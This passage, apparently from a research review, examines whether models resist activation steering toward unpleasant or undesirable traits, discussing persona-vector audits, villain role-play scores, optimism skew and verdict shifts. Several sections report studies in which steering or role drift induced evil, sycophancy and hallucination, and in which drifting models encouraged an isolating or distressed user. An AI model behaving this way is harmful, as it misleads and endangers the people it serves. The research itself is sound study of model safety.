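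Feng and colleagues conclude that safety training blocks self-interest, but they apply this explanation inconsistently. For Qwen, they class carelessness as a trait that safety training doesn't target, which would explain why it rose so easily. For Llama, they list carelessness and antagonism as traits that conflict with safety training, and credit their vectors with overcoming it. Because they use safety training to explain both success and failure, they need independent evidence of what the training targeted. Alternatively, the self-interest vector may be weak, because Qwen may have written few selfish examples even when told to. Solitary, which is neither harmful nor especially unpleasant, also reached only 62.

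Suppressing nervousness would be a poor way to make a model safer. Qwen gave unsafe responses to 25.3% of the harmful requests in a standard test without steering, 21.1% when steered toward nervousness, and 29.1% when steered toward carelessness.

The layer made an enormous difference. The table shows the score at strength 1 for five of Qwen's 28 layers.

| Pole | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 | Layer 25 |
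|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 3.6 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 84.4 | 17.5 |
| Nervous | 14.1 | 17.2 | 19.5 | 45.5 | 21.2 |
| Outgoing | 48.3 | 56.5 | 65.6 | 84.4 | 63.9 |
| Self-interested | 7.6 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 8.2 |

Testing only layer 15 would have suggested that Qwen is hard to steer toward both carelessness and nervousness. At strength 1, nervousness is much harder to reach than an outgoing manner, but the two are almost equal at strength 2.

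Both points may help reconcile Feng and colleagues' results with Sheta's. *The Steerable Self*, a companion abstract on small Llama models, reports that vectors raised the average judge score by about 25% at the best layer. In Qwen, the average over the ten poles rose by 45% at strength 1 and 69% at strength 2. If Sheta's steering was milder, neuroticism could have lagged for the same reason as in Qwen at strength 1. The companion abstract also places the directions in early-to-middle layers, whereas nervousness in Qwen responded well only at layer 20. Layers in different model families don't correspond exactly, so this is only a guess.

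Model size alone is unlikely to explain the results. Wang and colleagues' fear vector worked 97% of the time in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so at least one small Llama model can sound frightened when steered. In Qwen, their fear vector never worked, but Feng and colleagues' nervousness vector did. Fear and nervousness are similar, so the difference in method is the most likely reason. Wang and colleagues added their vectors only at the last token of the user's message, and only one of their ten layers was layer 20 or deeper.

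### Forced choices and written answers

Whether a trait seems steerable also depends on how the model has to show it. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They used linear regression to find the direction in the model's activations that best predicted each trait score.

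For extraversion, Frising and Balcells showed the model five outgoing and five introverted statements and asked it to choose the five that suited it best. As they moved from negative to positive steering, the model switched in steps from introverted statements to outgoing ones. When the prompt also described an extroverted character, steering had no effect. They saw little change in open-ended answers, such as an account of a difficult decision, though they judged this by reading examples, without a numerical score. They did not run the forced-choice test on neuroticism.

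In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) steered 14 instruct models toward and away from all five traits, raising the strength until the text stopped being fluent. They found the opposite pattern, with difference-of-means vectors working more predictably in written answers than on a questionnaire. The vectors also beat the P² prompt in written answers in 11 of the 14 models. Cho and colleagues found a similar result when they tested steering vectors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The traits were recognisable in dialogue, but the correlation between the intended trait level and the questionnaire score was only 0.15 when the model had to reply with a single digit.

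Two differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement. Frising and Balcells used directions that predict trait scores, and such directions can steer poorly. They also added these directions only at the last token of the prompt, which may be enough to change a short choice but not a long answer. Blas and colleagues added theirs at every token the model wrote, and found that the effect weakened when they skipped tokens.

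Their experiment also limits how common strong resistance to neuroticism could be. In 13 models, they measured how five traits changed in each of two directions as steering strength went from zero to the best setting. Of the 130 resulting curves, 125 were at least roughly straight. Even if all five exceptions were for raising neuroticism, it would still have risen roughly in proportion to steering strength in eight of the 13 models. However, the straight curves don't show whether neuroticism rose as steeply as the other traits, and the experiment only covered answers of up to 64 tokens.

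## Undesirable characters: refused, dormant or easily drawn out

A neurotic character is unpleasant but rarely dangerous, and safety training mainly targets danger. Comparing other traits can help show whether models resist danger or unpleasantness. Sombreness is unpleasant but safe, while sycophancy, or agreeing with the user whatever the facts, is pleasant but can do harm. If safety training causes the resistance, evil should be hard to bring out and sombreness easy. If models resist unpleasantness itself, evil and sombreness should both be hard to bring out and sycophancy easy.

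*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that the vectors for evil and rudeness changed in parallel during OLMo 3 7B's pretraining, which suggests that the model represents the two traits in related ways. Steering toward one could therefore bring out some of the other.

### An audit of 53 traits

In July 2026, researchers published an audit of 53 traits in two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Of these, 19 were general traits (including evil, anger and the Big Five), 17 were traits of a therapist, 8 of a primary-school teacher and 9 of an AI agent carrying out tasks. For each trait, the researchers computed a persona vector and added it at several layers, at strengths from 0 to 2.5. A judge model then scored the answers from 0 to 100.

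The auditors sorted the traits into three categories. A model already shows natural traits without steering, with a score of 70 as the cut-off. Steerable traits rise by at least 10 points on average when the auditors add the vector. For intractable traits, the ordinary method gives no usable vector because the model refuses to write examples. Moving the 70-point cut-off by 5 points changed no labels, but moving the 10-point cut-off by 5 points changed up to 10 labels in each model.

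Some traits classed as natural may not come naturally to the models. Four traits in Qwen3-8B and five in gpt-oss-20b scored below 70 without steering but were still classed that way, probably because steering barely raised their scores. The oddest case is humour in gpt-oss-20b, whose score fell by an average of 27 points when the auditors steered toward it, probably because the steering vector was faulty or too strong.

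The table shows how many traits were steerable in three of the four domains.

| Domain | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| General | 16 of 19 | 7 of 18 |
| Primary-school teaching | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Agent work | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

All nine agent traits, such as resourcefulness and collaboration, were natural in both models. So were patience, gentleness and the other caring traits of a teacher, while playfulness was steerable in both. The models differed most on general traits. Qwen3-8B had three natural traits and no intractable ones, while gpt-oss-20b had seven natural and four intractable. The auditors suggest that gpt-oss-20b's post-training pushed harder toward some traits and against others, but this is only a guess because the models differ in size and family.

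In the fourth domain, a board-certified psychologist independently judged which of the 17 therapist traits were desirable. The models' default behaviour matched these judgements on 16 of the 17 traits. Only one expert judged the traits, but the result fits the idea that post-training makes desirable behaviour the default and leaves much of the rest dormant.

Steering produced the largest gains on traits that these defaults exclude. The next table lists the top five traits in each model and their average gain, in points, across all layers tested.

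| Qwen3-8B | Gain | gpt-oss-20b | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbole | 42.3 | Hyperbole | 45.5 |
| Rudeness | 40.8 | Playfulness | 39.8 |
| Rigid use of protocols | 39.3 | Excessive validation | 35.0 |
| Hallucination | 38.6 | Sycophancy | 32.7 |
| Over-identifying with a client | 36.6 | Over-interpretation | 29.7 |

Most of the traits on this list exaggerate something or break a rule of good assistance. Valence doesn't explain the list, since rudeness is unpleasant but playfulness, sycophancy and excessive validation are pleasant, and a hallucinated fact can have any tone. By contrast, steering toward respectfulness, dependability or trustworthiness changed Qwen3-8B's scores by less than 2 points.

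### Optimism, sombreness, anger, apathy and rudeness

Steering Qwen3-8B seems to have worked for all five of the general traits that bear most directly on tone. Rudeness had the second-largest average gain of all 53 traits. Anger and apathy, along with neuroticism, were among the general traits that rose most at their best layer. Optimism and sombreness were probably steerable too, since the three natural general traits appear to be agreeableness, conscientiousness and talkativeness. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by contrast, Wang and colleagues' anger and sadness vectors almost always failed.

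Pleasant traits tend to start higher than unpleasant ones and so have less room to rise, which means the results don't show that Qwen3-8B is easier to steer toward unpleasant tones. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b, for example, started at 76.0 and gained 10.3 points, just enough to count as steerable. That gain is about a quarter of the one for rudeness in Qwen3-8B, but it used 43% of the available room. If rudeness started at zero, its gain used 41%. These two figures come from different models, so they don't show that the traits are equally steerable.

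Subtracting the optimism vector would have tested resistance to negative tones more directly. The auditors didn't systematically test negative strengths, so the audit can't show whether either model moves as readily toward pessimism as toward optimism. They also didn't run a control with random vectors of the same length.

Another weakness is that gpt-oss-20b was the judge, so it scored its own answers as well as Qwen3-8B's. The auditors compared its scores with GPT-4.1-mini's on a third model's answers, but that can't rule out a bias toward its own writing. The averages also include layers where steering hardly works, so they understate how strongly a trait can be steered at its best layer.

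### Defaults hold when traits are combined

Real requests often combine traits, as when a user asks for a narrator who is bleak but conscientious. The auditors steered Qwen3-8B toward two general traits at once, testing all 171 possible pairs.

| Pair | Both stayed high | One suppressed the other | Both fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
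| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

In the mixed pairs, the natural trait always survived, and in nearly half of them it suppressed the steerable one. The auditors call the natural traits anchors. A default trait can therefore suppress an added tone that is easy to bring out alone, if someone strengthens that default at the same time.

Many of the pairs that collapsed included anger, rudeness or sarcasm, such as anger with evil and evil with sarcasm. The combined steering may have been too strong, since each pair received both vectors at the same layer and at the strongest setting. The sum of two equally long, nearly perpendicular vectors is about 1.4 times as long as either, which may be enough to damage the text. This is a simpler explanation than hostile traits being fragile in combination. Natural traits also have an advantage because they score highly without steering.

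### When a model won't supply examples

Evil is the clearest test of safety training, and several small models can be steered toward it. In the original persona-vectors work, Anthropic induced evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When steered with the evil vector, the models began to talk about unethical acts. Qwen3-8B could also be steered toward evil in the audit.

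The auditors could not extract the trait from gpt-oss-20b in the ordinary way, but it turned out to be present. Refusals also reappeared in the model's reasoning, the text it writes before answering. "Intractable" therefore means only that the ordinary extraction method failed.

Ordinary training can bring out undesirable traits too. Anthropic trained models on maths answers that contained mistakes, and the models' replies then showed evil, sycophancy and hallucination. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), training instruct models directly on examples of a trait raised its expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. Subtracting the trait's vector from the original models brought expression below 6%. The text mostly stayed coherent, but steering a Llama model away from hallucination reduced coherence to 40%.

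The same experiments suggest that persona vectors partly overlap with refusal. Adding a vector during training to keep the model from learning the trait also changed how the model handled harmful requests, mostly for the better. A low score for evil may therefore reflect refusals as well as a milder character.

The word "evil" also covers several kinds of character. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* sorted the evil answers used to build its vectors by motive. Some characters did harm as a means to an end, and some for pleasure. Few lashed out after an insult or justified harm with an ideal, so a vector built from these answers is a poor guide to whether a model would resist playing a fanatic.

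A weak steering method can make any of these traits look harder to elicit than it is. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared steering methods on the persona-vector traits at a fixed level of coherence. Adding a constant difference-of-means vector gave an average trait score of 46.1 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 49.8 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 74.8 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A method that imitates how a prompt changes the activations raised these to 91.8, 99.1 and 87.2, a gain of about half the scale in the two Llama models. The averages pool all the traits, so they don't show whether the undesirable ones gained most.

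### Which kinds of behaviour peak early

The audit used only persona vectors and did not compare them with prompts. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared the two for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They added vectors at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for trait expression, coherence and relevance.

As steering strength increased, trait scores generally rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout. Archetypes, such as pirates and vegan advocates, and formatting features, such as punctuation, reached the highest peaks. Personality traits and misaligned behaviours, such as deception and manipulation, peaked lower and began to fall at lower strengths. On its own, this would suggest that models cannot be steered as far toward undesirable characters.

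The category averages give a different ranking.

| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Personality traits peak below archetypes in the first analysis but score 24 points above them here. The averages may come from different steering strengths, since a category that peaks at a low steering strength scores worse when stronger settings are included. Bas and Novak attribute the averages to what each behaviour requires, arguing that steering can change a disposition but can't supply the biographical facts needed to imitate Marie Curie.

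The score for misaligned behaviours is probably too high. Bas and Novak treated refusals as missing data, so the 71.3 average covers only the answers that the judge could score. If the model had refused four times in ten, counting those refusals as zero would lower the average to 43. The steered text was also much less coherent than the prompted text, with a mean coherence score of 49.3 compared with about 88.

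The category also provides little evidence about unpleasant tones. Steering had the largest advantage over prompting for hallucination, power seeking and sycophancy, none of which requires a hostile or gloomy voice. It did worse than prompting for psychopathy, which is closer to cruelty, but that may be because layer 15 didn't suit the trait.

### Playing a villain

Fiction gives a model a legitimate reason to portray a bad character. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this, using 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. They told each model that it was an expert actor, described the character and the scene, and let it continue the story. A second model then looked for lapses in character and gave each a penalty from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores for models among the strongest in late 2025.

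| Character | Score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

Most of the decline comes between flawed characters and egoists. The score drops only another 0.09 when characters are malicious as well as selfish. Using vectors, Feng and colleagues similarly found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct resisted self-interest more than any other undesirable trait. The pattern held when Yi and colleagues addressed the model as the character instead of as an actor. Letting models reason first didn't help, and the villain score went from 2.59 to 2.57.

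Among villains, hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52) characters had the highest average penalties. Yi and colleagues read this as a conflict with training for honesty and helpfulness. But the differences between traits are small, and some don't fit that explanation. Loyal moral paragons averaged 3.43, about the same as manipulative egoists at 3.42.

When models failed, they were often too hostile. In one scene, the fairy queen Maeve tries to charm her way into the tower of a suspicious king. Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match with insults and physical threats, while GLM-4.6, the Chinese model with the best villain score, wrote a tense exchange of smiles and provocations. Claude produced anger easily here but left out the deceit that made Maeve a villain. A model that resisted unpleasant tones would have made the scene too mild instead.

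Individual characters give mixed support. Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive bully of *Trainspotting*, had a low penalty of 1.29, while the scheming Roger of Conté had 3.84. But John Beecham, who is violent, paranoid and cruel, had the highest penalty, so crude villains are not always easy to draw out.

Safety training is a plausible cause of the decline, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Yi and colleagues point to the Claude models, which ranked near the top for general chat but between 10th and 16th of 18 for villains. But the two lowest scores belonged to DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, which they don't describe as unusually safety-trained. They also didn't test any base models. Villains made up only 2.6% of the portrayals in their full collection, so models may have read fewer good examples of them.

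The scoring formula could also have widened or narrowed the gap. It adds 0.15 points for every turn a character speaks, to make up for the extra chances of a mistake. Ten extra turns therefore add 1.5 points, more than the 0.59-point gap between paragons and villains. If models wrote shorter scenes for villains, part of the decline would be due to length.

### Drifting out of the default character

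Models can also leave their default character when nobody asks them to. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. They then subtracted the mean of these role averages from the model's average activations for its ordinary answers, which gave a direction pointing toward the default assistant.

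When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, the largest axis of variation ran from calm, methodical and conscientious to bitter, mercurial and flippant. Unlike bitterness, flippancy often isn't unpleasant. The traits least like Qwen's default character included "goofy" and "irreverent", and Gemma's included "poetic" and "romantic". The default character is therefore far from many pleasant tones as well as unpleasant ones.

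Some of this structure was present before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from Gemma's instruct model and added it to the base model, which then described itself less often as anxious or impatient, but also less often as energetic or enthusiastic. Pushing toward the assistant made the base model more even-tempered, not simply more cheerful.

Steering the instruct models away from the assistant end made them more willing to take on a new identity. Qwen, told to act as an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma became mystical and theatrical. These changes make harmful behaviour more likely, though they aren't evil in themselves. Lu and colleagues had models play a role in one turn and then sent a harmful request in the next. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with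 correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though the two were about equally far from the assistant.

To study drift without such instructions, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous answer. Practical requests brought the models back toward the assistant.

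The most worrying answers in these conversations were often affectionate. Qwen promised to stay forever with a user who was cutting off everyone else, and Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. A judge looking for hostility or gloom could have rated both as pleasant. Lu and colleagues prevented such replies by keeping the activations from falling below the assistant's usual position on the axis. In a separate test with prompts that assign a harmful persona, the same method cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

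## Optimistic and pessimistic framing in prompts

A prompt can contain good or bad news without asking for a particular tone. If preference-trained models resist negative influence in general, bad news should move their forecasts, verdicts and values less than good news does. One small test of forecasts fits this pattern, but the results for verdicts and values mostly don't, and they vary with what the model is judging.

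### Forecasts after good and bad news

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave chat models short scenarios, such as a startup with limited funds, and asked how likely an outcome was, from 0 to 100. They then added one encouraging or discouraging sentence. For the startup, they added either that several customers had stayed for multiple contracts or that expenses were rising almost as fast as revenue.

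In GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the encouraging sentences raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points, while the discouraging ones lowered them by only 7 to 10. A lack of room to fall can't explain the difference, because the models' average estimates for success started near the middle of the scale, at about 54 and 43.

However, the sentences may not have been equally strong evidence. Loyal customers are clearly good news for a startup, whereas expenses that grow more slowly than revenue are only mildly bad news. A careful human forecaster might also have changed their forecast more after the first sentence than after the second. A fairer test would use pairs of sentences that people rate as equally informative.

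### What the skew score measures

Cho and Koshiyama's main result is about how models lean before anyone adds good or bad news. For each of 60 scenarios, they asked for the probability of a good outcome and, in a separate question, the probability of the matching bad one. In one scenario a student is preparing for an exam, and the two outcomes are passing and not passing. The two answers should add up to 100. The skew score measures how far they miss:

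$$\text{skew} = P_{\text{good}} - (100 - P_{\text{bad}}) = P_{\text{good}} + P_{\text{bad}} - 100$$

Cho and Koshiyama treat a positive skew as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. By this measure, 14 of 16 chat models were optimistic, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were pessimistic.

But skew depends only on the sum of the two answers, so swapping them leaves it unchanged. GPT-5.4 once gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, for a skew of −8, which counts as pessimistic. Answering 20% for passing and 72% for failing would also score −8. Skew therefore measures whether a model gives the two outcomes together too much or too little probability, not whether it favours the good one.

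The average answers of six models show how much this matters.

| Model | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Skew | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

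All six models judged the same scenarios, so the last column is a better guide than skew to which models expect good outcomes more. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 lean further toward bad outcomes than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they count as optimistic by skew, while Sonnet counts as pessimistic.

### Skew in base and chat models

Cho and Koshiyama also computed the skew of 11 base models and their chat versions.

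| Model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
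| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the scores of all five Qwen models and raised those of all four Llama models. This shows that post-training changed the total probability the models give to the two outcomes, but not that it made Llama more optimistic and Qwen less so, as Cho and Koshiyama conclude. The chat version of Gemma-2-2b gave answers that added up to 136 on average, which is incoherent whether or not it is also optimistic. In the two largest Qwen3 models, post-training brought the sum from 116 to within about 2 points of 100, which looks more like better consistency than greater pessimism.

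The base scores are also less reliable than the chat scores. Only 58% to 63% of the answers from the two Llama-3.1 base models were in a readable format, and only 11% of those from Mistral's base model. According to Cho and Koshiyama, the unreadable Llama answers were not concentrated in questions about good or bad outcomes. But a base model's readable answers may not depend on the question. A model that answered 33 every time would have a skew of −34, almost exactly the score of the smallest Llama base model.

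The score also changes with the type of question. In a pilot with seven chat models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked each model how strongly it would recommend a course of action and how strongly it would recommend the alternative. Six of the seven models skewed negative on these recommendations, although all seven skewed positive on forecasts. Llama 3.3 70B went from +13 on forecasts to −70 on recommendations, where its two ratings added up to only about 30. It tended to advise against both options, so its negative skew wasn't simply caution about acting.

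### Verdicts after a run of rejections

A model's earlier verdicts can also form a negative context. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 chat models answer yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each item appeared in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with answers already filled in. Those answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The models judged every item ten times in each condition.

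Temkit compared the two one-sided histories by measuring how far each one moved the rate of "yes" and "no" answers, in either direction, from the rate in a fresh conversation. The changes are paired by item, so a difference can't come from one history having been tested on more changeable items. Over 2,733 pairs, the average change was 16.9 percentage points after a "no" history and 11.1 after a "yes" history, a ratio of 1.52.

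Negative context therefore changed these models' answers more than positive context did, but it did not make the answers more negative. The next table gives the average change in "yes" answers compared with a fresh conversation.

| Earlier verdicts | Change in "yes" answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | +11.3 |
| Balanced | +10.1 |
| Mostly "yes" | +5.3 |

Temkit describes the "no" and balanced histories as pushing models toward "no", but its scoring formula and results imply the opposite. For these two histories, the score is the rate of "no" answers with the history minus the rate without it. The average score was negative, so "no" answers became rarer. Individual cases show the same pattern. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" ten times out of ten in a fresh conversation, but approved it ten times out of ten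 after a run of mostly "no" verdicts.

One possible reason is contrast. The "no" histories contained items that deserved rejection, such as code with serious security holes, and a borderline item may look acceptable after several of those. But contrast can't explain why the models were also more lenient after balanced and "yes" histories than in a fresh conversation.

Temkit replaced the balanced history with 50 trivia questions, such as what the capital of France is, and repeated the code review on two models. The shift fell from 30 points to 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 in Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the leniency therefore came from the earlier verdicts, whether positive or negative, rather than from the conversation's length.

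The choice of baseline therefore matters. Compared with a balanced history, a "no" history raised "yes" answers by 1.2 points, while a "yes" history lowered them by 4.8. The positive context has the larger effect in this comparison, so the ratio of 1.52 doesn't show that models generally respond more to rejection than to approval.

The word "no" might also have an effect apart from rejection. Temkit tested this by asking GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B "Should this code be rejected?", so that "no" meant approval. "No" histories should still have the larger effect if the word matters, but "yes" histories should if rejection matters. The ratio between the two effects fell from 1.41 to 1.12 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 1.11 to 0.98 in Llama. With only 21 pieces of code, none of these ratios was clearly different from 1, so both explanations remain possible.

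The effect depended more clearly on what was being judged. Adding a history changed a model's most common verdict in 29% of the code-review cases, 11% of the comment cases and 6% of the meal cases. Verdicts also shifted more on items that a model judged inconsistently in a fresh conversation than on those it always judged the same way. A history of 5 earlier verdicts had about the same effect as one of 50.

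### Matched cues toward each of two options

"Yes" and "no" histories differ in content as well as direction, because good code and bad code are different texts. Blandfort and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only which option a cue favours. In their triage test, a model chooses which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. The cues include a survey result, the user's preference and an appeal to what a helpful assistant would do.

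In an invented example from the paper, a model chooses to save the young 60% of the time without a cue. A cue favoring the young raises this to 80%, a shift of 0.98 in log-odds. The matching cue for the old raises their share from 40% to 45%, a shift of only 0.20, so this model is much easier to steer toward saving the young than the old.

Real models also responded unequally in 44% of the triage cases where they had no detectable preference to begin with. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off was about equally likely to save men and women. Telling it that it was male didn't change this, but when told it was female, it saved the women 99% of the time.

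When models had a preference in the triage test, cues for the preferred group tended to work better than cues against it, although the relationship was weak. Cues against the preferred group were also more likely to backfire. Among cues with a significant effect, 26% of those against the preferred group made the model favour it more, while 13% of those for it made the model favour it less.

This pattern doesn't hold for other kinds of choices. In the second test, BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, models with stronger preferences were easier to push away from those preferences. For the third, on everyday dilemmas, the paper reports a correlation of −0.36 in one place and 0.07 in another, so the direction is unclear.

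The BBQ questions also allow a comparison by valence. Each describes an ambiguous scene with two people and asks which one did something good (such as acting responsibly) or bad (such as being forgetful). The table gives the percentage of answers that chose the old or low-income person, averaged over models and cues.

| Question | No cue | Cue for the other group | Cue for this group | Gap between cues |
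|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good trait, old person | 41 | 27 | 58 | 31 |
| Bad trait, old person | 57 | 45 | 68 | 23 |
| Good trait, low-income person | 42 | 27 | 64 | 37 |
| Bad trait, low-income person | 68 | 49 | 71 | 22 |

Cues moved the answers further on questions about good traits. On questions about bad traits, significant effects were also two to three times as likely to run opposite to the intended direction. This isn't good evidence that the models resist negative judgements, because Blandfort and colleagues had removed the option "unknown". Every answer to a question about a bad trait therefore blamed somebody, and the cues could only change who that was.

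The answers to the income questions suggest that the models resisted blaming a particular group. A cue toward high-income people lowered by 19 percentage points the share of answers that blamed the low-income person, while a cue toward low-income people raised it by only 3. The models already blamed the low-income person 68% of the time, so they were easier to steer away from a stereotype than further toward it.

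These results don't show how models respond to a gloomy cue, because the cues had the same tone in both directions. The emotional cue, for instance, was that the user would be really happy if the model chose the named group.

In the triage test, reasoning reduced the effects of the emotional appeal, the user's preference and role-play by an average of 65%, but more than tripled the effect of three example choices in the prompt. A comparison of cheerful and gloomy prompts could therefore give different results with reasoning on and off, particularly if one prompt appeals to the user's feelings and the other gives examples.

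### Values under criticism

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether criticism could turn models against a value. They used ten values from an established psychological theory, in which universalism means concern for all people and for nature, and power means status and control over people and resources. In one prompt, they told the model that proponents consider a value essential for social progress, then asked about its benefits. In the other, they told it that critics believe the value can hinder progress or cause harm, then asked about its downsides. GPT-4o scored the attitude in each answer from −2 (strong rejection) to +2 (strong defence).

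When prompted for criticism, ten chat models gave average scores of +0.79 for universalism and +0.57 for self-direction (independent thought and action). No model scored either value negatively, but six other values, including power, achievement and tradition, did receive negative scores. The average scores for power and conformity were slightly negative, at −0.06 and −0.11, even when the prompt asked about their benefits.

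These prompts had no neutral version, so the scores can't distinguish a model's resistance to steering from its initial lean. A model that starts strongly in favour of universalism could shift a long way in response to a critical prompt and still score above zero.

Another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments did include a neutral prompt. The models gave advice on dilemmas, such as whether a country should build a dam that increases its dominance but damages ecosystems downstream. They answered with no assigned role, as someone who supports a value, or as someone who supports the competing value. GPT-4o rated how strongly the advice reflected each value on a six-point scale. The table gives the average over the ten models, where zero is a model's own average rating.

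| Value | Supporting role | No role | Opposing role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 1.97 | 1.90 | −0.82 |
| Power | 1.34 | −1.69 | −1.86 |

Universalism fell by 2.7 points under an opposing role and hardly rose under a supporting one, while power rose by 3.0 points under a supporting role and hardly fell under an opposing one. Both patterns are consistent with limited room to move, since advice given without a role was already near the top of the scale for universalism and near the bottom for power. Universalism was the value that models defended best against criticism, but it was easy to suppress by giving them a character who rejects it.

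In an exploratory test, Zhang and colleagues also compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-32B. Under criticism, the score for universalism was +0.15 in the base model and +0.58 in the instruct model, and the score for power was −0.67 and −1.35, respectively. The instruct model was therefore harder to turn against universalism and easier to turn against power.

One score rose and the other fell, which suggests that training affected the two values differently. A general shift toward positive output would have raised both scores, and a general improvement in following the prompt would have lowered both. But the result comes from one pair of models, and training may have changed how much the model favours each value by default without changing how far criticism moves it.

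An alarming context also affected the two versions differently. Zhang and colleagues told the models that any delay would lead to total systemic failure, and that they had to choose between two values immediately. In the base model, the priority of power rose by 2.97 points and that of universalism fell by 1.87. In the instruct model, power rose by only 0.77 and universalism rose by 0.07. But hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, changed more in the instruct model, where it fell by 0.96, than in the base model, where it rose by 0.30. The instruct model was therefore not consistently less responsive to alarm. The experiment had no matching reassuring prompt, so it can't show whether alarm affects the instruct model more than reassurance does.

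The effect of negative context varied too much between kinds of judgement to come from a general resistance to it. Discouraging facts moved forecasts less than encouraging ones, but compared with verdicts in a fresh conversation, a run of rejections shifted verdicts more than a run of approvals did. Criticism turned models against power as a value, but not against universalism. A test of whether a model resists a gloomy prompt therefore has to use the judgement in question and include a neutral prompt as well as positive and negative cues of equal strength.

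## Whether preference training is the cause

The usual case for blaming preference training makes four claims:

1. People who compare two answers tend to choose the more pleasant one.
2. Reward models learn this preference.
3. Training on the reward model's scores makes the language model more pleasant.
4. The trained model then resists steering toward unpleasant tones.

There is reasonable evidence that preference training can make a model more cheerful by default. Resistance to steering needs separate evidence, because a model can become more cheerful and still respond to steering as much as before.

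### Whether people prefer pleasant answers

Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chat models, suggest that people like a pleasant tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers by tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive, ignoring the topic and the user's messages. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. When Arena removed the estimated effects of formatting, emojis and tone from its rankings, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

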